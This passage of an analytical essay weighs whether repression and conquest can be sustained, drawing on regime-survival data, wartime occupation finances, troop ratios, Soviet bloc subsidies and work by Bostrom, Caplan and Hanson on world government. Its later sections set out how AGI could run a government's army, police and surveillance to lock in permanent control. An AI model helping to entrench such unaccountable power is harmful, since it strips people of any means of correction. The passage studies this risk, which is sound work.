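Even if a crackdown keeps a government in power for a year, that does not show that repression works for generations. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the group that holds power and the rules for choosing its leaders, so one regime can outlast several rulers.

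Regimes run by a dominant party lasted 26 years on average, compared with 11 for those built around one man and 7 for military regimes. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, a party regime would have about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, and a military regime would have less than one chance in 2,000.

During the Cold War, autocracies fell most often through coups. Elections and popular uprisings became more important afterwards. About half of the autocracies that fell were replaced by another autocracy. A regime's fall is poor evidence that repression can no longer be sustained, since the next ruler may use just as much.

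Mehrl and Choulis found secret police in 47 per cent of the years that countries spent under party rule, but in only about a quarter of the years under military, royal or personal rule. This fits the idea that secret police help regimes last, although some monarchies have lasted for generations without them. A ruling party also gives many people careers to protect and can settle who rules next, so secret police may be only part of the reason party regimes last.

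### Poverty and control in North Korea

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 despite extreme poverty, and has twice passed power from father to son. A famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million, but did not cause a revolt.

North Korea tries to stop dissent long before a crowd can form. Households belong to neighbourhood units of roughly 20 to 40 families, whose leaders report on them. The authorities may also punish a political offender's parents and children, which deters people who would risk their own lives but not their families'. A United Nations commission estimated in 2014 that political prison camps held 80,000 to 120,000 people, or about 0.4 per cent of the population. The state still uses force despite the fear it has created, because carrying out its threats keeps them believable.

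Even North Korea's control is incomplete. When state rations failed during the 1990s famine, people survived by trading in illegal markets, and the government later tolerated many of them. In 2009 it wiped out much of the traders' savings by replacing the currency, then relaxed some of its new restrictions after unusual public anger.

The Kims also have protection that many dictators lack. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and sends back many of the people who escape across the border, while nuclear weapons discourage a foreign invasion. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria survived the uprising of 2011 with Russian and Iranian support, but collapsed within two weeks in 2024, when Russia and Iran were busy elsewhere and its poorly paid army would not fight.

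These cases suggest that repression lasts when the police can break up opposition early and the armed forces will shoot if that fails. The ruler also needs some protection from invasion and enough money, from his own economy or a foreign patron, to keep the police and soldiers loyal, but he doesn't need a prosperous population. With only a few well-known cases, we can identify conditions that have helped rulers survive but can't tell how much each one matters.

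A repressive regime can survive without growing stronger, however. The two Koreas had similar incomes per head around 1970, but South Korea's central bank now estimates that its economy is about 60 times the size of the North's. Central planning, sanctions and military spending explain much of that gap, so repression is only part of the cause. The Kims have kept power in the North, but they have not come close to ruling the whole peninsula since their invasion of the South failed in the Korean War.

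## Whether ruling more territory pays for itself

A country that wins a war of conquest still has to govern what it has taken. Suppose a province would produce Y if everyone in it cooperated. Resistance, flight and fear destroy a share l of that output, and the conqueror takes a share x of the rest. If G is the cost of his garrison and A the cost of administration, holding the province pays when

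x × (1 − l) × Y > G + A

Suppose a province could produce 1,000, but resistance cuts output by a fifth. If the conqueror takes 30 per cent of the rest, he collects 240. With a garrison costing 100 and officials costing 60, he gains 80. If he raises his share to 50 per cent, people may hide goods and stop working until half of the 1,000 is gone. He then collects 250, and if he needs a garrison costing 200 while officials still cost 60, he loses 10.

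The test leaves out the costs of the war of conquest and of any response by rival states. These may well decide whether a war was worth fighting, but they come from other armies, not from controlling subjects.

### What Germany took from occupied Europe

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) argues that a ruthless occupier can profit from conquering a modern country. By the 1990s many political scientists believed that nationalism had made this impossible, because the people would strike and sabotage until the occupier had spent his gains on suppressing them. Liberman argues that a rich country has more to take, and that its people depend on wages and on food from elsewhere, so an occupier can make them work or starve. Good roads and communications also help his police as well as his opponents.

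Liberman's cases are the German occupations in both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc. Conquest paid poorly in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, which Liberman attributes to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness.

France after 1940 fits his argument well. Germany charged the French government "occupation costs" of 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupation cost. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II*, set out the payments:

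| Year | Paid to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total equals 111 per cent of French output in 1939. Looted goods raise it to 147 per cent, according to White in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*.

The Bank of France credited this money to a German account, so the Germans did not have to collect it themselves. They spent it on French goods at an exchange rate that overvalued their own currency by at least half. Marshal Pétain's government, based at Vichy, paid in roughly equal parts by raising taxes, borrowing and creating money. Most French officials had accepted the German victory as final and wanted a good place in the new Europe.

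Fewer than 40,000 Germans, many of them too old or unfit for the front, administered France until 1943, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. The average French worker produced about 22,000 francs a year before the war. If each German administrator cost five times that, all of them together would have cost about 4.3 billion francs a year, or 3 per cent of what France paid Germany in 1941. Germany also stationed combat troops in France, partly to guard against a British landing. Even if it needed ten times as many men to keep order, at the same cost per man, it would have kept more than two thirds of the French payments.

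The returns from the rest of Europe were less impressive. Klemann, in *The Economics of the Second World War*, calculates that occupied Europe's contributions, including booty and forced labour, covered 28.6 per cent of the cost of Germany's war, although the occupied economies' combined pre-war output was about twice Germany's. Per unit of pre-war output, Germany therefore got about a fifth as much from its conquests as from its own economy. Western Europe contributed at a higher rate, about 30 per cent of Germany's, or about 40 per cent after allowing for the years before and after its occupation. The adjusted figure is close to Liberman's rule of thumb that a conquered country is worth half a committed ally.

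Klemann attributes the shortfall to German policy rather than sabotage. French factories ran out of coal and raw materials because Nazi leaders kept these for Germany. When deliveries disappointed them, they seized young men to work in Germany, and two went into hiding for every one taken. The Netherlands contributed 1,667 marks per person and France only 955, so a better-organised occupier could probably have taken more from France.

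Germany was far more brutal in Eastern Europe than in Western Europe, but brutality alone earned it little there. Excluding booty and forced labour, Eastern Europe contributed 90 marks a head, compared with 1,170 in Western Europe. The east was poorer to begin with, armies fought across it for years, and the Germans destroyed much of what they could not carry away. Political choices also affected how much Germany extracted. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, but Denmark only about a tenth.

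Four years of plunder also provide little evidence about how much permanent rule would yield. The French economy shrank, and official rations fell from 2,500 calories a day to as few as 1,200. An occupier who needs money for a war can accept that damage, but one who wants to collect revenue for a century would have to take much less.

In *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of the book, Danchev asks whether conquest pays in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra, but those places lacked the large, intact industries that the argument is about. A more serious problem is how the sample was selected. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out that an occupier can start extracting wealth only after winning, so the sample favours peoples who were fairly easy to subdue. Britain might have been much less profitable to occupy than France, for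 the same reasons that it was harder to defeat.

### Wealth that a conqueror can't carry off

Even a docile population may be worth less to a conqueror than it used to be. Brooks argues that the richest economies now depend on skills, new ideas and foreign partners, which are harder to seize than coal or wheat. Skilled people can leave, and a machine is worth less without the staff who know how to run it.

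New ideas also need investors willing to take risks, who have little reason to trust a conqueror who can confiscate whatever succeeds. He could supply the capital himself, but then he would have less to invest at home. He also has to check that people are working, which is harder with an engineer than with a miner, because an engineer staring out of the window may be idle or solving a problem. Closer supervision would probably make her less inventive.

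A conqueror may also capture only one stage of production. If a car's engine comes from one country and its transmission from another, an invader who takes the transmission factory must buy or build the rest. Foreign firms will look for another supplier, since the factory might be bombed or its exports banned. Money is even easier to move. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched bank computers in Kuwait City and found that the money had already been wired abroad.

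An earlier version of this argument held that an occupier would have to ban the computers and photocopiers on which a modern economy depends. Liberman replied that cameras, databases and hidden microphones help the police more than they help rebels. That is a good answer about resistance, but it doesn't address investors or missing suppliers.

Brooks reasons mostly from how firms behave in peacetime. No power has conquered a highly advanced economy since he wrote, so nobody knows how large these losses would be. The losses also depend on people, money and orders having somewhere else to go. A conqueror who held every country in the supply chain would face fewer shortages of parts, though he would still need frightened engineers to come up with new ideas.

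### How many soldiers an occupation takes

The garrison is easier to estimate. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argues that its size should depend on how many people live in a country and not on how many guerrillas are fighting there, because most soldiers guard and control the population. He compared past operations by counting soldiers and police together:

| Operation | Security forces per 1,000 people |
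|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the surrender | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India, against Sikh militants | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 20 |

The American figure is about the same as the ratio of police officers to people in the United States. The ratios for Malaya and Northern Ireland are about nine times as high.

Twenty troops per 1,000 inhabitants became a popular rule of thumb, although Quinlivan called his cases suggestive. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that, by this rule, stabilising Iraq's 25 million people in 2003 would have taken 500,000 foreign troops. Soldiers also need time to rest and retrain. If a third of an army is abroad at any moment, keeping 500,000 troops in Iraq requires an army of 1.5 million, more than the entire active American military at the time.

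Later researchers have questioned the number. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density* says the number rests on questionable assumptions, and U.S. Army analysts object that the early comparisons mixed peaceful occupations, peacekeeping missions and guerrilla wars. A later statistical analysis of counterinsurgencies alone estimated a 50 per cent chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 people and a 75 per cent chance with 40. If that is right, no single ratio guarantees control, and raising the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent takes two and a half times as many troops.

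Whether a dominant power can hold another population depends on how large that population is relative to its own. A power that can keep 1 per cent of its people abroad as soldiers can control a population half its own size if it needs 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or four and a half times its own size at the German ratio of 2.2 per 1,000. Holding all 8 billion people in the world would take 160 million troops at the higher ratio and about 18 million at the lower one.

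Conquerors can relax this limit by recruiting locally. In Malaya, 71,000 of the roughly 111,000 full-time security forces were police, most of them local men. In France, Vichy's police did much of the policing for the Germans. Local recruits bring back the problem of disloyal subordinates, but they free an occupier from depending on its own country's birth rate.

Harshness doesn't reliably save troops either. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that armies fighting insurgents abroad need more troops per inhabitant when they coerce the population than when they try to win it over. This seems to contradict Liberman, but the occupations he studied mostly followed a clear defeat, while counterinsurgency data include only countries where people had already taken up arms. The troop ratios therefore probably overstate how many troops are needed to hold a beaten and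 intimidated population, and Liberman's cases probably understate the cost of holding a defiant one.

### The Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union held Eastern Europe for more than forty years, so its rule there is a better test of lasting control than wartime France. At first it took a great deal from East Germany, including whole factories, but later money flowed from the Soviet Union to East Germany.

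In *Soviet Subsidization of Trade with Eastern Europe* (1983), the economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous compared prices within the Soviet bloc with world market prices. The Soviet Union sold its satellites oil and raw materials cheaply, and paid more for their machinery than Western buyers would have. Marrese and Vanous estimated that this cost the Soviet Union tens of billions of dollars during the 1970s, and interpreted it as payment for political and military loyalty.

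Some of the oil subsidy came from the Soviet bloc's pricing rule, which from 1975 set prices at the average world price over the previous five years. If oil had cost 10 for three years and 30 for the next two, a satellite would pay 18 while buyers elsewhere paid 30. The subsidy therefore grew whenever world prices jumped, whether or not anyone in Moscow had decided to spend more on loyalty.

Other economists disputed the size and meaning of the subsidy. Kazimierz Poznanski thought that Marrese and Vanous had marked down East European machinery too heavily. If the Soviet Union paid 100 for a machine worth 50 in the West, the subsidy was 50, but if the machine was worth 75, the subsidy was only 25. Josef Brada argued that the prices reflected what was scarce inside the bloc. Franklyn Holzman attributed the losses largely to the closed trading bloc, which made its members buy from each other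 when they could have done better elsewhere. On Holzman's account, the empire was still expensive, but the satellites gained less than the Soviet Union lost.

Brooks cites a RAND estimate that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of national output in 1980, with 64 per cent of the money going to Eastern Europe. That would put the European share at nearly 2 per cent of output. As late as 1988, a report shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, by putting the subsidy at $17 billion a year.

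Liberman argues that the bloc was not a net loss, because the satellites spent more on their own armies than they received in subsidies, and those armies served Moscow. He also notes that Moscow needed to intervene on a large scale only three times. Brooks doubts that Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian troops would have fought loyally for Moscow. He adds that the region may have been quiet because of the Soviet troops and subsidies, in which case both should count as costs of control. Brooks's reading is more convincing for the 1980s than for the years just after the war, when Moscow took more out of East Germany than it put in.

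The burden of using force affected the Soviet decision on whether to send troops to Poland in 1981. Solidarity had become a mass movement there, and Polish leaders were preparing martial law. According to the minutes of a Politburo meeting on 10 December, KGB head Yuri Andropov opposed sending Soviet troops even if Solidarity came to power. He warned that Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet Union, whose own needs had to come first. At 20 soldiers per 1,000 people, occupying Poland would have taken about 720,000 men, and the Soviet army was already fighting in Afghanistan.

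Unlike Strabo's sums about Britain, these minutes record a ruler's colleagues weighing the cost before a decision. But nobody had to act on Andropov's words, because General Wojciech Jaruzelski successfully imposed martial law with Polish forces three days later. If he had failed, the Politburo might have changed its mind.

Cost also helps explain why Mikhail Gorbachev let the satellite states go in 1989. But Moscow had paid for them for many years, and their cost, 2 per cent of output, was much less than it spent on defence. Gorbachev also wanted better relations and trade with the West, and Soviet nuclear weapons had made a buffer of satellites less important. The bloc had become a burden, but the Soviet Union could have kept paying for it for as long as its leaders thought the territory worth having.

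### Whether costs rise faster than size

None of these cases shows that a large empire must cost more per person than a small one. If each official can supervise ten people, the number of officials grows in proportion to the number of subjects, as it did for the inspectors who watched other inspectors. An empire with ten times as many subjects needs ten times as many officials, but it also has ten times as many taxpayers to support them.

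The economist Oliver Williamson suggested that the size of a firm may be limited because orders are only partly carried out at each level. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), he assumed that each layer carries out only a fraction α of what the layer above intends, so the share left after n layers is αⁿ. If α is 90 per cent, five layers carry out 59 per cent of what the top intended, and eight carry out 43 per cent.

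This can make it unprofitable for an empire to grow. Suppose each person would yield 100 if officials carried out the ruler's orders perfectly, controlling each person costs 50, and each official supervises ten people.

| Layers | People governed | Yield per person | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 59 | 0.9 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 53 | 3.1 million |
| 7 | 10 million | 48 | −22 million |

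If officials carry out 90 per cent of their orders, the ruler should stop at six layers, which is enough to govern a city. At 95 per cent, ten layers still yield 60 per person and are enough to govern 10 billion people, so expanding to the whole world would pay.

The number of layers in a hierarchy also grows slowly with population. If each supervisor oversees ten people, governing China's 1.4 billion people takes ten layers, which would be enough to cover everyone alive. Loss of control may explain why huge governments work badly, but it gives little reason to think that the world would be too large for a government that can run China.

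Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that whether loss of control limits a firm's size depends on how its supervisors check their subordinates. An emperor can also reduce loss of control by demanding less of governors. A governor who only has to send a fixed tribute each year has fewer orders to distort than one who has to run every school the way the capital wants.

Distance and difference could limit size in another way. In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore argue that a large country spreads the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but has to impose one set of policies on people who want different things. In their basic model, people live along a line and like their government less the further they are from it, in geography or in preferences. Let k be the fixed cost of a government, a the loss a person suffers per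 unit of distance, and δ the share of the population that a dictator has to keep content. The size that brings dictators the most revenue is

√(2k / (a × δ))

In this model, more diverse preferences make a country smaller, but only to the extent that its ruler needs people's consent. Compared with a dictator who has to please half of his people, one who has to please only an eighth will rule a country twice as large, and one who has to please only a fiftieth will rule a country five times as large.

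The model leaves out what a dictator must spend on repressing the people he ignores. If repression costs more in a diverse country, that spending would again limit the country's size. Even so, the model gives a good reason to expect dictatorships to be larger than democracies facing the same costs, and it fits the break-up of empires as more peoples gained a say in who governed them. The number of independent countries has more than doubled since 1945, though nationalism, war and freer trade also contributed.

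### The American nuclear monopoly

A state that could take more territory may also choose not to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses why a state with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world, might not use it. His historical example is the United States between 1945 and August 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have tried to create a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, or it could have offered to give up its nuclear monopoly to a strong world authority. Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war. The American government tried a version of the second plan in 1946, when Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy, but the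 Soviet Union refused.

It isn't clear that the American lead in atomic weapons was decisive. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet Union had about 175 million people, so occupying it with 20 soldiers per 1,000 people would have taken 3.5 million troops, more than twice the size of the American armed forces. At the ratio used in defeated Germany, 385,000 would have been enough, but only if the Soviet people had accepted defeat as the Germans did.

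Bostrom gives other reasons, besides the expense, why leaders might not attempt a takeover. They may doubt that the plan would work, or may gain too little from ruling the world to risk what they already have. Someone who values total power at only twice his present position, and expects to lose everything if he fails, should refuse any attempt with less than an even chance of success. Conspirators may also distrust each other. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, Bostrom asks what would stop 35 of the 60 from doing the same to the remaining 25.

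American officials gave their objections to a surprise attack in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of 1950. They doubted that it would force Moscow to give in, and expected many Americans to find it morally repugnant. These practical and moral objections fit Bostrom's broader list better than they fit a comparison of tribute with the cost of garrisons.

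## Repression by a power with no outside rival

If the United States had used its nuclear monopoly to disarm every other state, it would still have had to pay for policing the world, but no other state could have taken advantage of the resulting economic damage.

Suppose two powers each start with an output of 100. One spends 10 per cent of its output on control, and repression holds its growth to 2 per cent a year. The other spends nothing on control and grows at 3 per cent.

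| Years | Output of the freer power | Output of the repressive power | Left after paying for control | Share of the freer power's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 50 | 438 | 269 | 242 | 55% |
| 100 | 1,922 | 724 | 652 | 34% |

Most of the gap after 50 years comes from slower growth, because with equal growth the share would have stayed at 90 per cent. The gap can be fatal if the two powers are enemies. If the freer one spends 5 per cent of its output on its army, then to match that spending the repressive one must spend 9 per cent of what it has left after 50 years, and 15 per cent after 100 years.

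Without the freer power, the same ruler has 242 to spend instead of 90. He is poorer than he could have been, but he may never find out, and he can spend less on his army.

The cost of control would still limit a ruler if it grew faster than his revenue. Suppose control starts at 10 per cent of output, and spending on it rises by 3 per cent a year while output rises by 2 per cent. Control would then take 16 per cent of output after 50 years and a third after about 123 years. By that point, a ruler who taxes output at one third, as in Olson's example, would be spending all his revenue on control.

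Japan's history shows how much repression a ruler can sustain without a foreign rival. For more than two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, faced no serious foreign threat. They made regional lords spend about every other year in the capital and leave their families there as hostages, which used up much of the lords' income. Japan also almost completely suppressed the use of guns, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) mention in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report on how long institutions could last. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, and the shogunate fell within fifteen years. The fleet was not the only cause, because famines and debts had already weakened the shogunate.

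### The outside checks that would disappear

A bad singleton would face none of the outside checks that Bostrom lists: competition, invasion, emigration, imported inventions and the example of a better life abroad.

A world government would find control easier in some ways. It would not need a Berlin Wall or troops to guard one, and its opponents would have no foreign country to organise or broadcast from.

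The ruler would also lose the chance to copy foreign inventions, so his economy might grow even more slowly than in the example. His censors could no longer train their software on uncensored foreign posts, which helped in Yang's experiment.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies prevented challenges from within. He doesn't estimate what these technologies would cost, or explain why the people in charge of them would keep wanting the same things. He also points out that cryptography could make some centrally controlled singletons harder to create.

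### Why Stalin's and Mao's successors relaxed control

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were bound to end. He focuses on totalitarian regimes, which try to change how people think and behave, whereas most dictatorships demand only obedience. Stable totalitarianism means total control that lasts for many generations or indefinitely.

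Caplan argues that only a small fraction of these regimes' brutality was necessary to keep them in power. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. In a country of about 250 million, 5,000 prisoners would be one person in 50,000. Holding power may therefore take far less repression than the history of mass terror suggests, although memories of Stalin probably made the later threats more believable.

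Communist rule was also very secure when it did the most harm. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and died in office, while reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that new leaders could have continued totalitarian policies but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them.

Caplan (Econlib, 2010) argues that the weak point of the Soviet and Chinese regimes was succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let it be known that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev silenced that discussion but did not bring back mass killing. As the veterans of Stalin's time grew old, the party turned to Gorbachev, who was 54, and he lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping relaxed control soon after Mao died in 1976. Caplan rejects the idea that corruption brought down the Soviet Union.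 He thinks a Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

Caplan mainly attributes these changes of heart to leaders seeing that people in other countries were plainly richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel and notice this. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stagnates until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian state therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to foreign influence and falling behind.

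A world government would not face this choice, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. It could even avoid all change, which is a simpler rule to follow than avoiding only dangerous changes. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states would be fairly stable too, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant countries.

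Caplan acknowledges that he has few cases, and that the linked collapses in the Soviet bloc effectively count as one. He also separates cost from belief too sharply. By his own account, officials lost faith in their system because it made people poorer than their neighbours. This economic cost changed officials' minds without bankrupting their governments, and they could see it by comparing their countries with richer ones.

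A leader's determination is not always enough to keep him in power. Erich Honecker opposed reform in East Germany, but he fell when neither his own officers nor Moscow would use force to save him. Officials in a world state could still compare the present with the past, or one province with another, unless the ruler controlled the history books and kept every province equally poor.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make totalitarianism last much longer, because the greater danger to the regime comes from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans that could detect them and medicine that could keep a leader alive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing. Stalin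 and Mao are exceptions, and might have ruled for many more years if they had lived longer.

### Handing a government's aims to machines

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could solve the succession problem. They define this as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A government could give its aims to AI systems that don't age and have those systems run its army, police and administration. It would then no longer depend on generals who could refuse orders or successors who could abandon its aims.

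The government would first need to preserve a record of its aims. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error at a given point, and the errors are independent. A majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five is wrong about once in 100,000. Keeping copies on different continents would protect the record from any local disaster. The record could include whole artificial minds to judge how the founders' wishes apply to a new situation.

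AI systems might still change their aims as they learn about the world. The government could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original system, tell each one the facts in a different order and let them compare their conclusions. If a line of argument kept changing their aims, the government could forbid them to consider it. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology so that unfamiliar questions never came up.

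A power with no outside rival would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that it would need enough surveillance to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space, and that machines could carry out this surveillance cheaply.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- AI can do all the work the government needs.
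- The designers can give AI systems the aims they intend.
- The government starts with uncontested military and economic dominance.
- It wants to keep that dominance and will accept the price, which may include stagnation.

Researchers can't yet reliably give AI systems the aims they intend, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant government would find this easier. It could settle for AI of roughly human ability and check it with slow, expensive methods, because no competitor would be using something faster. They are confident about storing information and resisting attack, but less confident about preventing changes in aims, since they can't rule out every possible cause. They argue that institutions lasting millions of years are feasible, but they don't claim that anyone is likely to build them.

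A government seeking permanent control might at first pay only for enough stability to last a few decades, then use that time to develop better methods. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he is not very confident that AI-enforced institutions, or the other developments he describes, will come about.

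Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could permanently set the course of the far future this century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of this claim "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied one, but it starts with a government that is already dominant and has settled on its aims. That government's founders would first have to agree on what goals to give the AI, and the dispute would be unusually bitter if the losers could never reopen it.

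### Factions and the missing enemy

A ruler's own generals and ministers could still stage a coup even if the country had no foreign rivals. Even party regimes, which lasted 26 years on average, faced a risk of collapse of about 4 per cent a year. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need to keep that yearly risk below 0.07 per cent.

Ending foreign invasion would not reduce the risk nearly that much. Ending all foreign influence might reduce it more, since other countries have also encouraged coups and revolts. Nobody has measured how much of the total risk comes from abroad.

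A faction can also become a rival. A governor who commands a large army and keeps his province's taxes is about as dangerous to the central government as a hostile state would be. Once a province breaks away, the government can again face competition, and its subjects can again emigrate or see that people elsewhere live better. Caplan therefore regards secession as a serious danger to a totalitarian world. Splitting up military commands and rotating governors would help prevent it, but would also make the government less effective.

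A ruler without foreign enemies also loses a justification for repression. Caplan, drawing on George Orwell's novel *1984*, suggests that hostile states help each other by keeping each other's people fervent. A ruler can invent enemies, as Stalin did when he had harmless people shot as spies, but his generals may know the threat is false.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, generals are also more dangerous when the ruler has no enemy. In the earlier example, the ruler could safely let the army be three times as strong as his guards. With no threat at all, it can be only 1.2 times as strong before the general attempts a coup. With nobody to fight abroad, the ruler could keep a much smaller army, but it might be too weak to put down a sudden revolt.

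### Whether a world government would decay

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that a world government might slowly decay even if nobody attacked it. He compares it to old software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, its parts come to depend on each other in so many ways that every change is difficult. Eventually, it is usually easier to write a new program than to keep changing the old one. Legal systems also become more complicated and harder to change, and older companies tend to grow more slowly.

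New companies can replace old ones, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson adds that when the outside threat weakens, politicians are freer to fight each other and enrich themselves. Zupan (2015) makes a similar comparison to a monopoly that can overcharge its customers.

Hanson offers this as a question to investigate, and not all of his comparisons suggest that a world government would collapse. For example, he notes that a company's risk of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, even though its growth slows as it ages.

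The evidence is mixed on whether states become more likely to end as they age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). But Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, found that the risk for civilisations stays about the same at every age. The two studies count different things, since one civilisation can contain many successive states.

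Some of these premodern states ended in conquest, so their lifespans are a poor guide to how long a state would last with nobody left to conquer it. Some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but Scheffer says in a University of Exeter press release that they had to reinvent themselves. A totalitarian government that survived by reinventing itself might no longer be totalitarian.

Decay would limit a ruler's power if it made control more expensive faster than the economy grew, as in the example where control took a third of output after 123 years. Otherwise he could preside over a decaying world for a very long time. Hanson himself lists an entrenched global dictatorship among the risks of world government. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, because such governments seem to work worse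 at larger scales. (The number of layers of command gives only a weak reason to expect this.)

Hanson worries more about a competent world government. He has long proposed "futarchy", in which people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. A world government using futarchy to preserve itself and please its residents might prevent any rival from arising while humanity gradually died out. Its subjects would be comfortable, so it might need little repression.

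Hanson also doubts that machines could keep a government's aims fixed. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that software decays even though it doesn't age.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer a partial answer: software decays largely when people keep changing it and the machines around it. A government that forbade change would avoid much of this decay, but it would be badly prepared for a new disease or a failed harvest, and its officials would have to enforce the ban everywhere. They think a well-prepared AI government could survive even rare global disasters, but it would need advanced technology before progress stopped.

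### Estimates of the risk

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years, and then last at least another 1,000, at 5 per cent. He calls this guesswork and gives it mainly to make disagreements clearer. His figure changes with what happens in the meantime:

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
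| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers imply that Caplan sees at most about a one in five chance of a single world state, because a quarter of one fifth is 5 per cent. Yet he writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If he meant a single country and thought it more likely than not, his overall estimate should be above 12 per cent. The statements are consistent if he expects many countries to remain formally independent under a world government.

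*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a lower figure for roughly the next century. It describes two large obstacles: a regime would have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this.

80,000 Hours estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent control possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3 per cent, which is not far from Caplan's 5 per cent. The agreement is weak support for either figure, because both rest on judgement and 80,000 Hours draws on Caplan's work.

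The 5 per cent chance of success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so it doesn't apply to a ruler who has already defeated everyone else. Caplan's 25 per cent is more relevant, but it covers every kind of world government, including democratic ones that might never turn totalitarian. If half of all world governments stayed free, a 25 per cent overall risk would mean that a totalitarian one had a 50 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

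## How artificial intelligence changes the price of control

A government that wanted to rule for ever would have to watch everybody and be able to afford it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy*, Bostrom (2019) suggested what this might cost. He was working on a different question, which was how civilisation could survive if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city and one person in a million was willing to use it.

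### The price of watching everyone

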